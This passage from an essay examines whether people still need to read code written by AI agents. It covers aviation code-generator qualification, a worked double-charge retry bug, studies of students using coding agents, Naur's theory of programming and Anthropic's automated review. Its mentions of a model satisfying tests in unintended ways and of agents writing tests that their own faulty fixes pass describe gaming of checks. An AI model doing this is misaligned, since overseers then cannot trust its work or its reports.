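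Di Santi expects bad code to matter less once only machines read it, but he thinks "specification debt" will replace it as a problem. He means specifications that contradict themselves or rest on outdated assumptions, and oracles too weak to catch a model that satisfies the tests in an unintended way. His pricing specification already has some of this debt. Its 5% discount starts at 100,000 of a currency's smallest unit, which is 1,000 dollars but only 100 Bahraini dinars (about 265 dollars). The mistake has no effect yet because the specification has no tax rate for Bahrain. If the shop added one, every program generated from the specification would reproduce the mistake, and so would any oracle based on the specification.

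Somebody therefore has to read the specification closely, and the one for authorization takes 185 lines to state nine rules. An experienced programmer could write the same program in fewer lines of Python, which supports Gonzalez's argument that a sufficiently exact specification turns into code. But a sales manager who can't read Python could check the table of discounts, which is an advantage even if the specification is longer than the code.

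### How compilers earned trust

Nobody routinely reads the machine code a compiler produces, and under Di Santi's proposal people would treat a language model's output in much the same way. Whether that is reasonable depends on why people trust compilers.

Part of the reason is that a programming language has a definition. The C standard determines what `>` means for two whole numbers, so anyone can check whether a compiler translates it correctly. A compiler also follows fixed rules, so once its makers have established that it handles `>` correctly in a given setting, that result also holds for programs nobody has written yet. When a compiler makes a mistake, one user's report can lead to a fix for everyone.

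Even this trust has limits in the most critical aircraft software, where concerns about tracing machine code back to source code may lead to extra checks on the machine code (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*).

People have often predicted that a new layer of translation would make source code unnecessary. Thoughtworks' *Is a codeless future an illusion?* (2026) lists some of these predictions. COBOL was supposed to let business executives write software themselves, and in the 1980s "fourth-generation" languages were supposed to eliminate professional programmers. Diagram-based tools, including computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, later raised similar expectations. Each time, people went on writing code, though often in a more convenient language. Thoughtworks expects the same this time and, like Gonzalez, counts a sufficiently exact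 specification as source code.

The history of earlier tools is a good reason for caution, but those tools needed exact input, while a language model can produce something useful from a vague request. And even if an exact specification counts as source code, so that source code survives by definition, programmers might still stop reading Python.

GeneXus generated programs straight from a specification, and its users never read the code. From one description of a business, it produced the application, its documentation and the changes to its database. According to Di Santi, users could trust the output because the generator was deterministic (the same description always gave the same program) and accepted only the kinds of rules and data its makers had provided for. Similar tools owed their strength to the same restrictions. Di Santi acknowledges that a language model loses these guarantees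 because it accepts almost any description.

### Code generators that aviation authorities accept

Aviation has the most carefully worked-out rules for trusting generated code. Developers of aircraft software usually follow the guidance in DO-178C, but under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European regulator EASA, they may propose another method if it is equally safe. DO-178C grades software by the harm a failure could cause, and Level A is for failures that could be catastrophic. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools developers use.

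Engineers often design a flight-control system as a model, a diagram of connected blocks, and use a tool to turn the model into source code. A faulty tool could introduce an error into the aircraft's software, so developers must normally check its output as thoroughly as code that a person wrote. They can skip some of this checking if the tool is a qualified code generator, which Taft and colleagues define as one whose output can be trusted to match the model exactly, "with nothing left out, and nothing added". For Level A software, the generator must meet Tool Qualification Level 1, the strictest of five levels.

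In their account, a generator can reach that level of trust if its developers test how it handles each kind of block. For a "gain" block, which multiplies a signal by a constant, the developers put a monitor inside the generator that records every time such a block goes in, and a checker that confirms that the right multiplication comes out. They then run many models through the generator. A failed check means that the generator has a fault, and a monitor that never recorded anything means that the test models didn't include that case. A typical generator has more than 100 kinds of block, each with many variants, since the signal may be a single number or a table, made up of integers or fractions, with different rounding rules.

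This is expensive. Taft and colleagues report that estimates often run to hundreds of hours for every 1,000 lines of the tool, and that verifying a 100,000-line generator by traditional methods might cost about five million dollars. (They were developing a cheaper method for a generator that AdaCore, where two of them worked, was trying to qualify.) When they wrote in 2016, SCADE was the only commercial generator of this kind that had reached the top level. Its maker, Ansys, provides customers with the evidence they need to qualify it. Some companies build their own generators. According to Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017), the electronics company Thales qualified one at the second-highest level for a system a step below Level A.

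In return, developers can skip much of the reading. AdaCore advertises that customers who use a generator qualified at the top level don't need to review and test the source code separately. According to Pothon, qualification can replace most of the usual checks on source code, such as whether it follows the coding standard. Developers must still confirm that the generator processed all of its input files, and they can analyse the program's longest running time and memory use only once the code exists. They must also qualify the tool again for each system, although they can reuse much of the evidence.

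Qualification doesn't cover the model. As Pothon puts it, what is in the model is in the code, so if an engineer enters a gain of 10 where it should be 1, a perfect generator will put 10 into the aircraft's software. Someone therefore has to check the model carefully. With qualified generators, people now read the model instead of the source code, and this works because the model is exact. Most of Di Santi's requirements, however, are in English, and even a careful reader may not notice that a sentence has two meanings.

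Most code generators are never qualified, so their output needs the usual checks. NASA's *SWE-146* requirement calls for software teams to validate the generator and to verify generated source code by the same standards and processes as code that people write. Denney and Fischer note in *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* that the generators NASA used for flight code were typically unqualified. They built a tool that produces documents explaining generated code to help people review it.

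### When the generator varies

Aviation regulators have also considered generators whose output varies. Under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, only deterministic tools could qualify. A research report on software tools from the FAA, the American regulator, quotes the agency's attempt to clarify what "deterministic" meant. A tool's output could vary if someone could show that every possible variation was correct. For example, a drawing tool might store the same diagram in a different order each time without changing its meaning. But any tool that affected the final program on the aircraft had to produce exactly the same output from the same input.

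The FAA has since cancelled the order containing this wording, so it illustrates the regulator's reasoning but is not a current rule. Di Santi's generator would have failed the strict version, since he chose a setting that makes its output vary. It would be hard to justify even under the looser one, because nobody can list every program a language model might write from a page of English, let alone show that they are all correct.

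Repeatability alone would not solve the problem. Even if a model always gave the same program for the same specification, changing one word in the specification might change the whole program. When a developer adds a block to a diagram, a qualified generator still translates the other blocks by the same tested rules. A language model has no such rules that anyone can inspect, so tests on the old program provide little evidence about the new one. Pothon distinguishes work that developers do once, when they qualify a tool, from work they repeat for every version of the software. With a language model, they have to repeat nearly all the checking for every version.

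The model itself may also change. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) notes that using a different code generator, or the same one with different options, may produce different code, and that developers should analyse the effects. A team that buys access to a language model may have to switch to another version when the provider withdraws the one the team tested.

People can still trust a particular program. A team can test one of Di Santi's ten pricing programs thoroughly and keep using that file, even though the model would write a different one tomorrow. The variation matters when the team regenerates the program, as it normally would in Di Santi's scheme after changing the specification.

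Checking everything an untrusted generator produces is also an established practice. Taft and colleagues describe systems in which a separate tool compares the generated code with the model every time the generator runs. The checking tool can qualify at a lower level because it may miss an error but can't introduce one. Di Santi's plan similarly pairs an unreliable generator with a reliable oracle, but that oracle checked about 1,000 cases. The aviation tool is meant to establish that the code and the model are equivalent in every case, which requires a formal model and often a difficult proof.

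The check also has to be independent of the generator. Pothon warns that a single error could affect both the generator and the tool that checks it, and suggests using separate teams or different technical approaches. Di Santi similarly holds that the oracle should run deterministic tests instead of asking a model for its opinion. But he had a model write the pricing tests, and asked it to show its arithmetic so that a person could verify the expected answers. Like StrongDM's scenarios, deterministic tests can still contain the same misreading of the specification as the program.

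### Readable views on demand

People who stop storing readable code might still be able to produce it when they need it. At the workshop reported in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, some computing teachers speculated that models will eventually write programs in forms that nobody is expected to read, and translate them into whatever language a person wants when something goes wrong. One teacher had already told a model that he would never read a particular program and that the model should organise the code for its own use.

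Fowler's idea of a stored form with readable views is more controlled. In *Fragments*, he traces it to "language workbenches", which interested him almost two decades ago and also let people edit a program through its views. He says these tools never had much influence on software development, but wonders whether language models will revive the idea. The stored form could be compact enough for models to process efficiently. It would also be deterministic, which matters to him because he sees programming by prompt as partly "a sideways move into non-determinism".

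The two proposals differ in how far a reader can trust the view. A language workbench produces its views by fixed rules, so the view and the program match unless the tool has a fault. A language model that explains a low-level program might leave out an odd detail, such as the rule about free orders. Names are a particular risk, because if the low-level form has lost them, the model may take them from the specification. A function labelled `discount` would then show only what the code was supposed to do. Compiling the view and comparing the result with the stored program would catch an omitted rule but not a misleading name.

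One of the teachers raised a more basic objection. Models have become good at guessing what an ambiguous English sentence means, but the sentence is still ambiguous, and a person who can't read the precise form can't check the guess. Readable views would help with this only if enough people could still read code.

They would also need the right version of the program. Suppose a customer complains in June about a price from March, and the shop has regenerated its pricing program several times since. Running the model again on March's specification would probably produce a different program, perhaps without the fault. Di Santi recommends that researchers who repeat his experiment keep the generated programs or their hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. The shop would need to keep the programs themselves, because it could use a hash to confirm that a file is the one from March but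 not to recreate it.

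## Debugging code that someone else's agent wrote

Even when a company has kept the version of a program that failed, someone has to find the fault. That person often had no part in making the program, and if an agent wrote it, perhaps nobody at the company has ever read it.

### A customer charged twice

Suppose a customer buys an 80-dollar lamp and finds two charges of 80 dollars on her card. The shop's records show one payment. Its log, the running record that a program keeps of its own actions, has four lines about her order:

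```
14:02:07  order 7316  charge 8000  key a91f
14:02:17  order 7316  no answer in 10 s
14:02:17  order 7316  charge 8000  key 7c02
14:02:18  order 7316  paid
```

The key is a label that the shop attaches to each payment request. If two requests arrive with the same key, the payment company treats the second as a repeat and doesn't charge the card again. These two requests had different keys. The payment company confirms that it completed both charges and took 12 seconds to answer the first request. By then the shop's program had timed out and sent the second request.

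The investigator searches the source code for the words "no answer in 10 s" and finds this Python function:

```python
def pay(order):
    for attempt in range(3):
        key = new_key()
        log(order.id, "charge", order.total_cents, "key", key)
        try:
            receipt = payments.charge(order.card, order.total_cents, key, timeout=10)
            log(order.id, "paid")
            return receipt
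        except Timeout:
            log(order.id, "no answer in 10 s")
    raise PaymentFailed(order.id)
```

The line `key = new_key()` is inside the loop, so each attempt gets a new key and the payment company can't recognise a repeat. Moving that line above the loop fixes the fault. Reading the function also reveals a problem that no customer has reported yet. If all three attempts go unanswered, the program treats the order as unpaid, although the customer may have paid three times.

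An investigator without the source code would have the log, the running program and a specification. Suppose the specification has two rules: make up to three attempts if the payment company doesn't answer within ten seconds, and never charge a customer twice for one order. The program retries correctly but can charge a customer twice. The investigator could build a stand-in for the payment company, like StrongDM's copy of Okta, that accepts a charge but waits 12 seconds to answer. The program would send a second request with a new key, and she would have caught the fault without reading any code. She could then ask an agent to fix the fault and test the fix with the same stand-in.

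This works because the log pointed to the timeout. If the log had recorded only "paid", her only evidence of the fault would be a customer's bank statement, since the program would work correctly whenever she tried it. The experiment also doesn't show the cause. The program might make a new key for each attempt, or it might build the key from the order number and the time, so that two requests in the same second would share one. More experiments could find the cause, but she would have to think of each possibility first. She would discover the triple charge only if she thought of holding back all three answers, and she would need another set of experiments to learn whether refunds have the same fault. Someone with the source code could check all of this in a few minutes.

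### Students who built a game with an agent

The function above is short enough for any Python programmer to follow. But in a program of 50,000 lines, most of the work is finding the function with the bug, which is much easier for someone who already knows the program.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how well people know a program that an agent wrote for them. They had 54 computer science students at two American colleges build a web page for "zic-zac-zoe", a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or a column. The researchers gave each student up to 50 minutes and one of two randomly assigned tools, both of which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly, and the student could accept or reject its edits. The other was a chatbot that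 couldn't see the files and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so its users had to write or adapt the code themselves.

The agent group finished faster, and its pages met more of the requirements. Both groups then answered 12 questions about their own code and could see only the snippets in the questions.

| Question about the student's own program | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
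| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is in it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap is in the second row, where guessing would score 50%, so the agent group could barely recognise its own programs. But that row mostly tests memory, and someone investigating a bug normally has the code open. The last row is closer to debugging, because finding the double charge means working out what would happen if the `key` line moved. The two groups were level on that row. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that the agent's users understood how the page behaved even though they didn't know its code. The third row is more worrying for debugging, because someone who doesn't know what each piece of a program is for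 will be slow to find the piece that handles retries.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button and a win for holding all four corners. This time everyone used the chatbot. After adjustment for background skill, the agent group scored about four percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers' statistical model suggests that two effects cancelled out, with better starting code raising the agent group's score by about 18 points and weaker understanding of that code lowering it by about 20. Those two estimates are less reliable than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers randomly assigned which tool students used but not how well they understood the code.

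Reading the agent's edits seems to have helped a little. The seven students who at least sometimes accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who sometimes accepted them automatically by just sending their next prompt averaged 62%. However, the first group had also scored higher on a background quiz before the task, and even they understood their programs less well than the average chatbot user.

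Among students who used the agent, those whose code had fewer lines of JavaScript (the language that ran the game) and a smaller share of comments understood their programs better. This is only a correlation, since program length wasn't assigned at random and each student's prompts helped shape the code. A student who already knew JavaScript well may have asked for exactly what the task required, received less code, and understood it because of that prior knowledge. One student's agent added styling that the task didn't call for, which a firmer prompt might have prevented. The questions also came from each student's own file, and a short file has fewer names to remember. A test of whether brevity itself helps would have to randomly give people a long or short version of the same game.

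The comments may not have done any harm, either, since some students said that comments made it easier to see where new features should go. Very short code can also be terrible to read. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) shows a compact function that works out the day of the week using a table of numbers hidden in a string of characters. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible readability score, while four established readability formulas placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles.

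### Learning to debug by meeting errors

The students in that experiment already knew some web programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people using AI while learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The assistant could see their code and write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

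The group with AI was not significantly faster and did worse on the quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, while the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, so that result needs repeating.

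Their explanation is plausible, though. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. People learned how Trio works from some of the errors. For example, leaving out `await` produces a warning, and a programmer has to learn how Trio runs its tasks to get rid of it. The group with AI got less of this practice. If the result holds up, a team can't assume that people who spend their days reading and approving agents' code will be good at finding faults in it.

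The effect also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four participants who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24% on the quiz and took 31 minutes, longer than any other group of AI users. The two who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result averaged 86% in 24 minutes. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, but the second approach would be easy for any team to try.

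In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when they hand it to a model, but doubts that this matters as much as it seems, because employers pay engineers to deliver working software, not to learn. He adds that an engineer who learns 75% as much from each task would learn the same amount overall by doing a third more tasks. He also criticises the choice of GPT-4o, since much better models were available. These are fair points about a programmer's general education, but they are less relevant when someone needs to know one program in depth. Goedecke himself suspects that nothing really replaces working through a codebase by hand.

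Both experiments used models that are now well out of date. People using better models would have fewer mistakes to debug, but they would probably also give the code less attention. Neither experiment tested the hardest case, in which the investigator has never worked on the program.

### Naur's theory of programming

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the outside world, justify how it is written, and see how best to change it. Joshi's conceptual model is a similar idea, but Naur thought that no text could fully contain the theory, because it depends on recognising similarities that nobody can reduce to rules. For example,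 when the shop starts selling gift cards, a programmer who has the theory sees at once that paying with one is enough like paying by bank card to need the same protection against double charges.

In one of Naur's examples, one group of programmers had written a compiler and a second group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group was well motivated and had the full source code, written discussions of the design, and advice from the first group. The documentation discussed the compiler's simple structure at length, but in several major cases the second group proposed patches that would have destroyed it. The first group spotted the problem immediately and suggested simple changes that fitted the structure. Later programmers took over without the first group's help, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer effective.

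A team that accepts an agent's program without working through it takes on cognitive debt. In Naur's terms, the team has the program's text but not its theory. Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, even if the program still ran and produced useful results, because nobody could change it intelligently any more. By that definition, a program that no person ever understood would arguably be dead when it was released.

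Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, saw something like this happen to a student team that was building a product quickly. By the seventh or eighth week, the team couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. She suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before release, and that teams should record why they made a change as well as what changed. The shop, for example, might note that a retry must reuse the first attempt's key.

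Naur's argument also counts against some defenders of readable code. The second group of compiler programmers had readable code and still got the design wrong. Naur held that rebuilding a theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible", and that a new team would usually do better to throw the old program away and solve the problem afresh. This resembles Di Santi's plan to discard programs and regenerate them, except that Naur wanted the new team to solve the problem itself, because that is how it would acquire a theory. If an agent writes the replacement, the team still lacks a theory.

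"Strictly impossible" is too strong for debugging, however. Anyone who reads the `pay` function can learn enough to move one line, which takes far less understanding than extending a compiler. Naur's other main example, a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, concerns debugging directly. The experts who diagnosed its faults relied almost entirely on the annotated source code and their knowledge from years of work on the system, and they couldn't imagine any other document that would help. So they needed both the theory and the code.

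Not every team needs to avoid cognitive debt. Haldar's *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* compares it to financial leverage, which increases both gains and losses. A new company that may abandon its product next month could reasonably accept a program that nobody understands, though someone should understand the part that charges customers' cards.

### Calling the agent back

Shavit answers that the agent can always come back to repair its work. This argument is stronger than it first appears because the agent doesn't need to remember anything. It can read a large program in minutes, explain it, and change it. If that counts as having a theory in Naur's sense, rebuilding the theory, which Naur considered slow and frustrating for people, may now cost a few dollars each time. Given the log and the source code, a current agent would probably find the misplaced `key` line faster than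 most programmers. So a team loses little by relying on agents for ordinary faults. Four less ordinary situations are harder to reconcile with Shavit's view.

In the first, **the agent fails repeatedly.** Suppose the shop tells an agent only that some customers are paying twice. The agent makes the program wait 30 seconds for an answer instead of 10. Complaints fall, then return on a busy day. When the shop asks again, the agent has the program check the shop's records for an earlier payment before retrying, but this doesn't help because the shop never recorded the first charge. Both repairs could easily pass every test, especially if the agent wrote the tests. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' fixes tend to be longer than the reference fixes on a benchmark of real software problems, so each failed repair may leave more code for whoever investigates next to read.

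If one model can't fix a bug, another might. But the bugs that several models fail to fix will tend to be the hardest, and the people who then have to fix them will have had little practice on easier ones. HumanLayer tried to run a software factory without reading the code, and people ended up debugging it by hand.

It is less of a problem if the model that wrote the code has been retired. An agent starts each session afresh, so a new model is in about the same position as the old one. Retirement would matter if the shop had lost the only record of why the old model made its choices, or if the program were in a form that suited one model but was hard for others to follow. If models abandon human habits of clarity, as Shavit expects, a shop would need some assurance that later models could still follow its code.

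If the model's provider had an outage, the shop would keep charging some customers twice until the service returned. But most shops could turn off retries or refund a few people, and a second provider or a model running on the shop's own computers would cover most outages. For an ordinary business, an outage is a better reason to arrange a backup model than to keep programmers who know the code. A hospital or a stock exchange might not be able to wait even long enough to switch models.

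The last situation is **a fault that the agent can't reproduce.** The double charge happens only when the payment company accepts a charge and answers late. An agent that tried realistic orders could easily miss it, as random tests miss other rare faults, and it would never happen in a test system where the payment company always answered promptly. A person or an agent can still find the fault by reading the code, so this is more a reason to have legible source code than a reason for a person to read it.

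A person is still useful for checking the agent's diagnosis. Suppose the agent reports that the program makes a new key on every attempt. Anyone who knows some Python can confirm that from the `pay` function in a minute, even if finding it would have taken them a day. Someone who can't read the code has to trust the agent's explanation, and after two failed repairs they have good reason not to. Checking a diagnosis takes much less skill and time than making one, so a shop could get a lot of protection from a few people who can read code, as long as the code is legible.

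### Do agents work better on readable code?

If agents do most of the debugging, it matters whether legible code helps them too. *Beyond Human-Readable* tested a related question with logs instead of code. The experiment recorded 200 events from a simulated online shop in several formats. One event was "Payment failed for order #4521: insufficient funds" in plain English and `|E|PS|pf|o=4521|rs=insuf_funds` in the compressed format. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, then answered the same five diagnostic questions about each version.

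The compressed log was 17% shorter, but the session that used it consumed 67% more tokens and took seven minutes instead of about a minute and a half. The model apparently used the extra tokens and time to work out what the abbreviations meant. It answered all five questions correctly in every format, so clear wording saved tokens and time but didn't improve accuracy. Each format had only one session, so another run might have given quite different figures.

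Extending this to code takes some guesswork, because *Beyond Human-Readable* didn't test its recommendations on code. It recommends descriptive names for the same reason that plain logs worked better, but argues that fewer, larger files and fewer layers might suit agents better than people. It leaves a comparison of file structures to future work. It also acknowledges that structures that suit agents could be harder for people to review, and that agents might do worse with structures that were rare in their training data.

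Programmers' experience suggests that clear structure helps agents. In Thoughtworks' *Should we still design code for humans?* (2026), the programmer Valentina Servile reports that in tangled programs, agents make many more wrong assumptions, use more tokens and waste time on false leads when debugging. She thinks this is because agents learned from code that people had organised for other people. She offers no measurements, and she acknowledges a personal interest because she takes professional pride in readable code.

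Wang and Barr also say that readable code helps agents, but their study tests how well a formula predicts human ratings of 1,100 pieces of code, not how well agents work on them. Several parts of the formula measure how poorly a language model predicts pieces of the code, such as a misleading name, and the formula matches human ratings better than earlier ones did. So people and models probably have trouble with some of the same things. The match is only moderate, though (a correlation of about 0.63), and a model that predicts a name poorly may still repair the program correctly.

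Agents rarely describe their own changes as improvements to readability. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) found words such as "readability" and "clarity" in the messages of 4,115 of 1,382,314 commits by coding agents on GitHub, or 0.3%. An agent might write clear code in the first place or rename a variable without mentioning it, so this doesn't show that agents neglect readability. The study gives no comparable figure for people.

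The researchers then measured 403 of these commits that changed Python code. The code grew longer in 71.5% of them, and its score on a standard index of maintainability fell in 56.1%. The median fall was very small, and the index penalises length, so extra lines that make code clearer can lower its score. Still, a team that wants the next investigator to be able to follow its code should probably ask its agents explicitly for readable code. After the double charge, the shop could ask for a comment above the loop explaining why the key has to stay there, so that no person or agent moves it back.

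## Anthropic: who reads the code when a model writes most of it

Anthropic builds its products largely with Claude Code, its own coding agent. It kept code review but gave most of the reading to models, whereas StrongDM banned code review when agents took over writing the code. Anthropic has published some figures on the results of its approach.

### How much there is to read

Four of those figures are easy to mix up.

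| Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | Share of merged lines of code that Claude wrote | May 2026 |
| Over 90% | Share of "code contributions" that Claude wrote | September 2026 |
| 8 times | Lines merged per day by the typical engineer | Second quarter of 2026, against 2024 |
| Over 45 times | Average daily code contributed per engineer | Third quarter of 2026, against 2024 |

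The May and second-quarter figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The other two come from the company's stock market prospectus, as reported by Montoro (2026) in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, so the figures don't show that output per engineer rose from 8 to 45 times the 2024 level in three months. A few engineers who run many agents at once can also raise the average without changing the typical engineer's output much. Anthropic says even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

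*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes entering Anthropic's main shared repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. Reviewing 30,000 changes a day at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, a full day's work for more than 300 people.

### The path of a change

Wang wrote that account with Osmani and another colleague. It covers the team that builds Claude Code, which keeps its code in a separate repository. Suppose an engineer on the team asks Claude to add a button that exports a conversation. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude writes the code and runs the tests, and a second agent, starting fresh, reads the change.

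The pull request then has to pass another set of automatic tests. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change.

Next, a classifier (a program that sorts changes by risk) determines whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Once the change has any approvals it needs, the tests run again on the latest version of the program. The new button goes in behind a flag, a switch that lets the team turn a feature off quickly. Anthropic's employees try it first, and then the team releases it gradually to customers.

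So a change can now merge without a person approving it. A few weeks earlier, Osmani had written that a person at Anthropic still approved every change that merged and decided how closely to read it. Either the practice changed or the Claude Code team went further than the rest of the company.

Anthropic's products have moved in the same direction. When the company first offered its automated reviewer to customers, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call", and the reviewer's documentation, *Code Review*, says that the findings neither approve nor block a change. In November the company launched Claude Ship, which can approve changes under policies that a team sets, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026). Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship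 may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Agents also commonly respond to review comments. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, writes that an agent may already have fixed what a reviewer found by the time the author comes back.

The Claude Code team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks how many people approve each change, how much they comment and how long changes wait for them. It also watches for incidents and reverts (changes it has to undo). If those rise, Wang reasons, the team has only moved people's time from reviewing to repairing.

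From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the number of reverts may not have fallen. If merged changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts. The share also leaves out bugs that the team fixed with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and it could fall only because agents split their work into smaller changes.

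### What the automated reviewer finds

The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer. People may have read some of the earlier pull requests without having anything to say, but Anthropic acknowledges that many changes were skimmed rather than read closely. In one case, the automated reviewer flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken the sign-in system of a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

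Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. This figure measures what Kaner calls false alarms, and probably understates them, because an engineer may ignore a doubtful finding, or make a harmless edit to resolve it, without marking it incorrect. The figure does not measure misses, which are the problems the reviewer fails to find.

The average number of findings by size of change is weak evidence about what the agents miss. Changes of over 1,000 lines receive 7.5 findings on average, and changes of under 50 lines receive 0.5. Large changes therefore receive fewer than 0.75 findings per 100 lines, while small ones receive more than one. Large changes may contain more repetitive code that is hard to get wrong, or the agents may read them less thoroughly, as people do.

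Automated review can also go on too long. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

Anthropic looked back at old code changes and estimated that its automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai, its website for using Claude. This is the best evidence on what the reviewer misses.

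The engineers who wrote the code had missed all of those bugs, and so, presumably, had the colleagues who approved it. The approvers weren't necessarily careless. Osmani guesses that code that fails in production often looks fine in the "diff", the display of changed lines that a reviewer sees. In the double charge from the previous section, for example, the retry loop looks tidy, and a reviewer could spot the problem only by knowing how the payment company treats keys.

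The analysis included only bugs that people had missed, so people would score zero on it however good they were, and it can't show whether the model is a better reviewer. In a hypothetical case, engineers write 100 serious bugs, reviewers catch 70, and the other 30 cause incidents. The model would catch ten of those 30. Whether it could replace the reviewers depends on how many of the 70 bugs they caught it would also catch, which Anthropic doesn't report.

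| Of the 70 bugs people caught, the model catches | Bugs missed by people alone | Bugs missed by the model alone | Bugs missed by both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

In both rows, the people and the model together miss the fewest bugs. The model alone would miss slightly fewer than people alone in the first row (25 instead of 30) and many more in the second (50 instead of 30). So the finding is a good reason to add automated review, but it is hardly evidence that a company can do without human review.

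The analysis has some weaknesses even as a case for adding the model. Whoever ran it knew which bugs had caused trouble. At the time, a warning about one of them might have been one comment among eight, and it would have helped only if an engineer took it seriously. Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents it examined, so "a third" could mean three bugs or a hundred. It also describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, but Claude now writes most of the code. A reviewing model may share the misunderstandings of the model that wrote the change, in which case it would catch fewer of that model's bugs than of a person's.

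About two thirds of the bugs would have got past both the people and the model, which helps explain why the Claude Code team puts so much effort into flags and quick reverts.

### The other 86% of comments

In the 2013 Microsoft study, about 80 of the 570 review comments concerned defects, so an automated reviewer that found every bug would replace only those comments. Most of the others passed on knowledge or advice. An agent can also suggest a better approach, but if another agent makes the change, no colleague learns from the suggestion.

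Counting comments is a crude measure of the value of review, since one comment that prevents an outage may matter more than a hundred about naming. The study also describes one company thirteen years ago. Still, a team that evaluates its substitute for review by reverts and incidents could lose nearly everything the other 490 comments provided without either number changing.

Wang counts shared understanding as one of the two jobs of code review. But according to InfoQ, the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase. That was probably true of most large programs before agents existed. It becomes more serious if there are parts nobody understands at all, which is how a team builds up cognitive debt.

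Anthropic quotes two anonymous employees who seem to have felt the loss. One used to ask colleagues for small favours, such as help with a script, and now asks Claude. Claude is faster, but the employee calls each request "a lost bid for human collaboration". The other feels unnecessary when everything works, but on days when everything breaks realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

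### The cost of checking and the cost of undoing

Osmani works on Claude Code at Anthropic and says he is not neutral. He expects every industry to stop reading most of its code line by line once it has another good reason to trust it. He thinks the speed of that change depends on how much effort it takes to check work that nobody has read and to undo failures that the checks miss.

This explains much of what the Claude Code team does. A broken export button is easy to detect, and the team can turn it off with a flag, so a person gains little by reading its code. It also explains why aircraft makers will be slow to do the same. Nobody can undo a crash, and regulators can't certify a language model the way they would an older code generator.

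Suppose an engineer's time costs 120 dollars an hour, so reading a change for five minutes costs 10 dollars. Suppose also that one such reading in 1,000 catches a failure that every other check would have missed. The team then pays 10,000 dollars for each failure it prevents this way. It should read every change if a typical failure costs a million dollars to undo, and none if it costs 500. Anthropic put the average price of an automated review at 15 to 25 dollars, which is more than the five-minute reading costs, although a person would need far longer than five minutes to be as thorough.

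The one-in-1,000 figure is hard to check once a team stops reading code, because the team can no longer measure how often reading would have helped. It could then go on relying on an estimate from a time when people wrote most of the code. The team could keep the estimate current by having people closely read a random sample of changes.

The damage from a failure is also harder to undo than the change that caused it. Turning off a flag stops a program from leaking customers' records, but only once someone notices the leak, and it doesn't get back the records that have already leaked. Customers also bear much of the harm, while the software company pays for all the checking. A company that weighs only its own losses against what it spends on checking will therefore stop reading code too early.

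### If the model means harm

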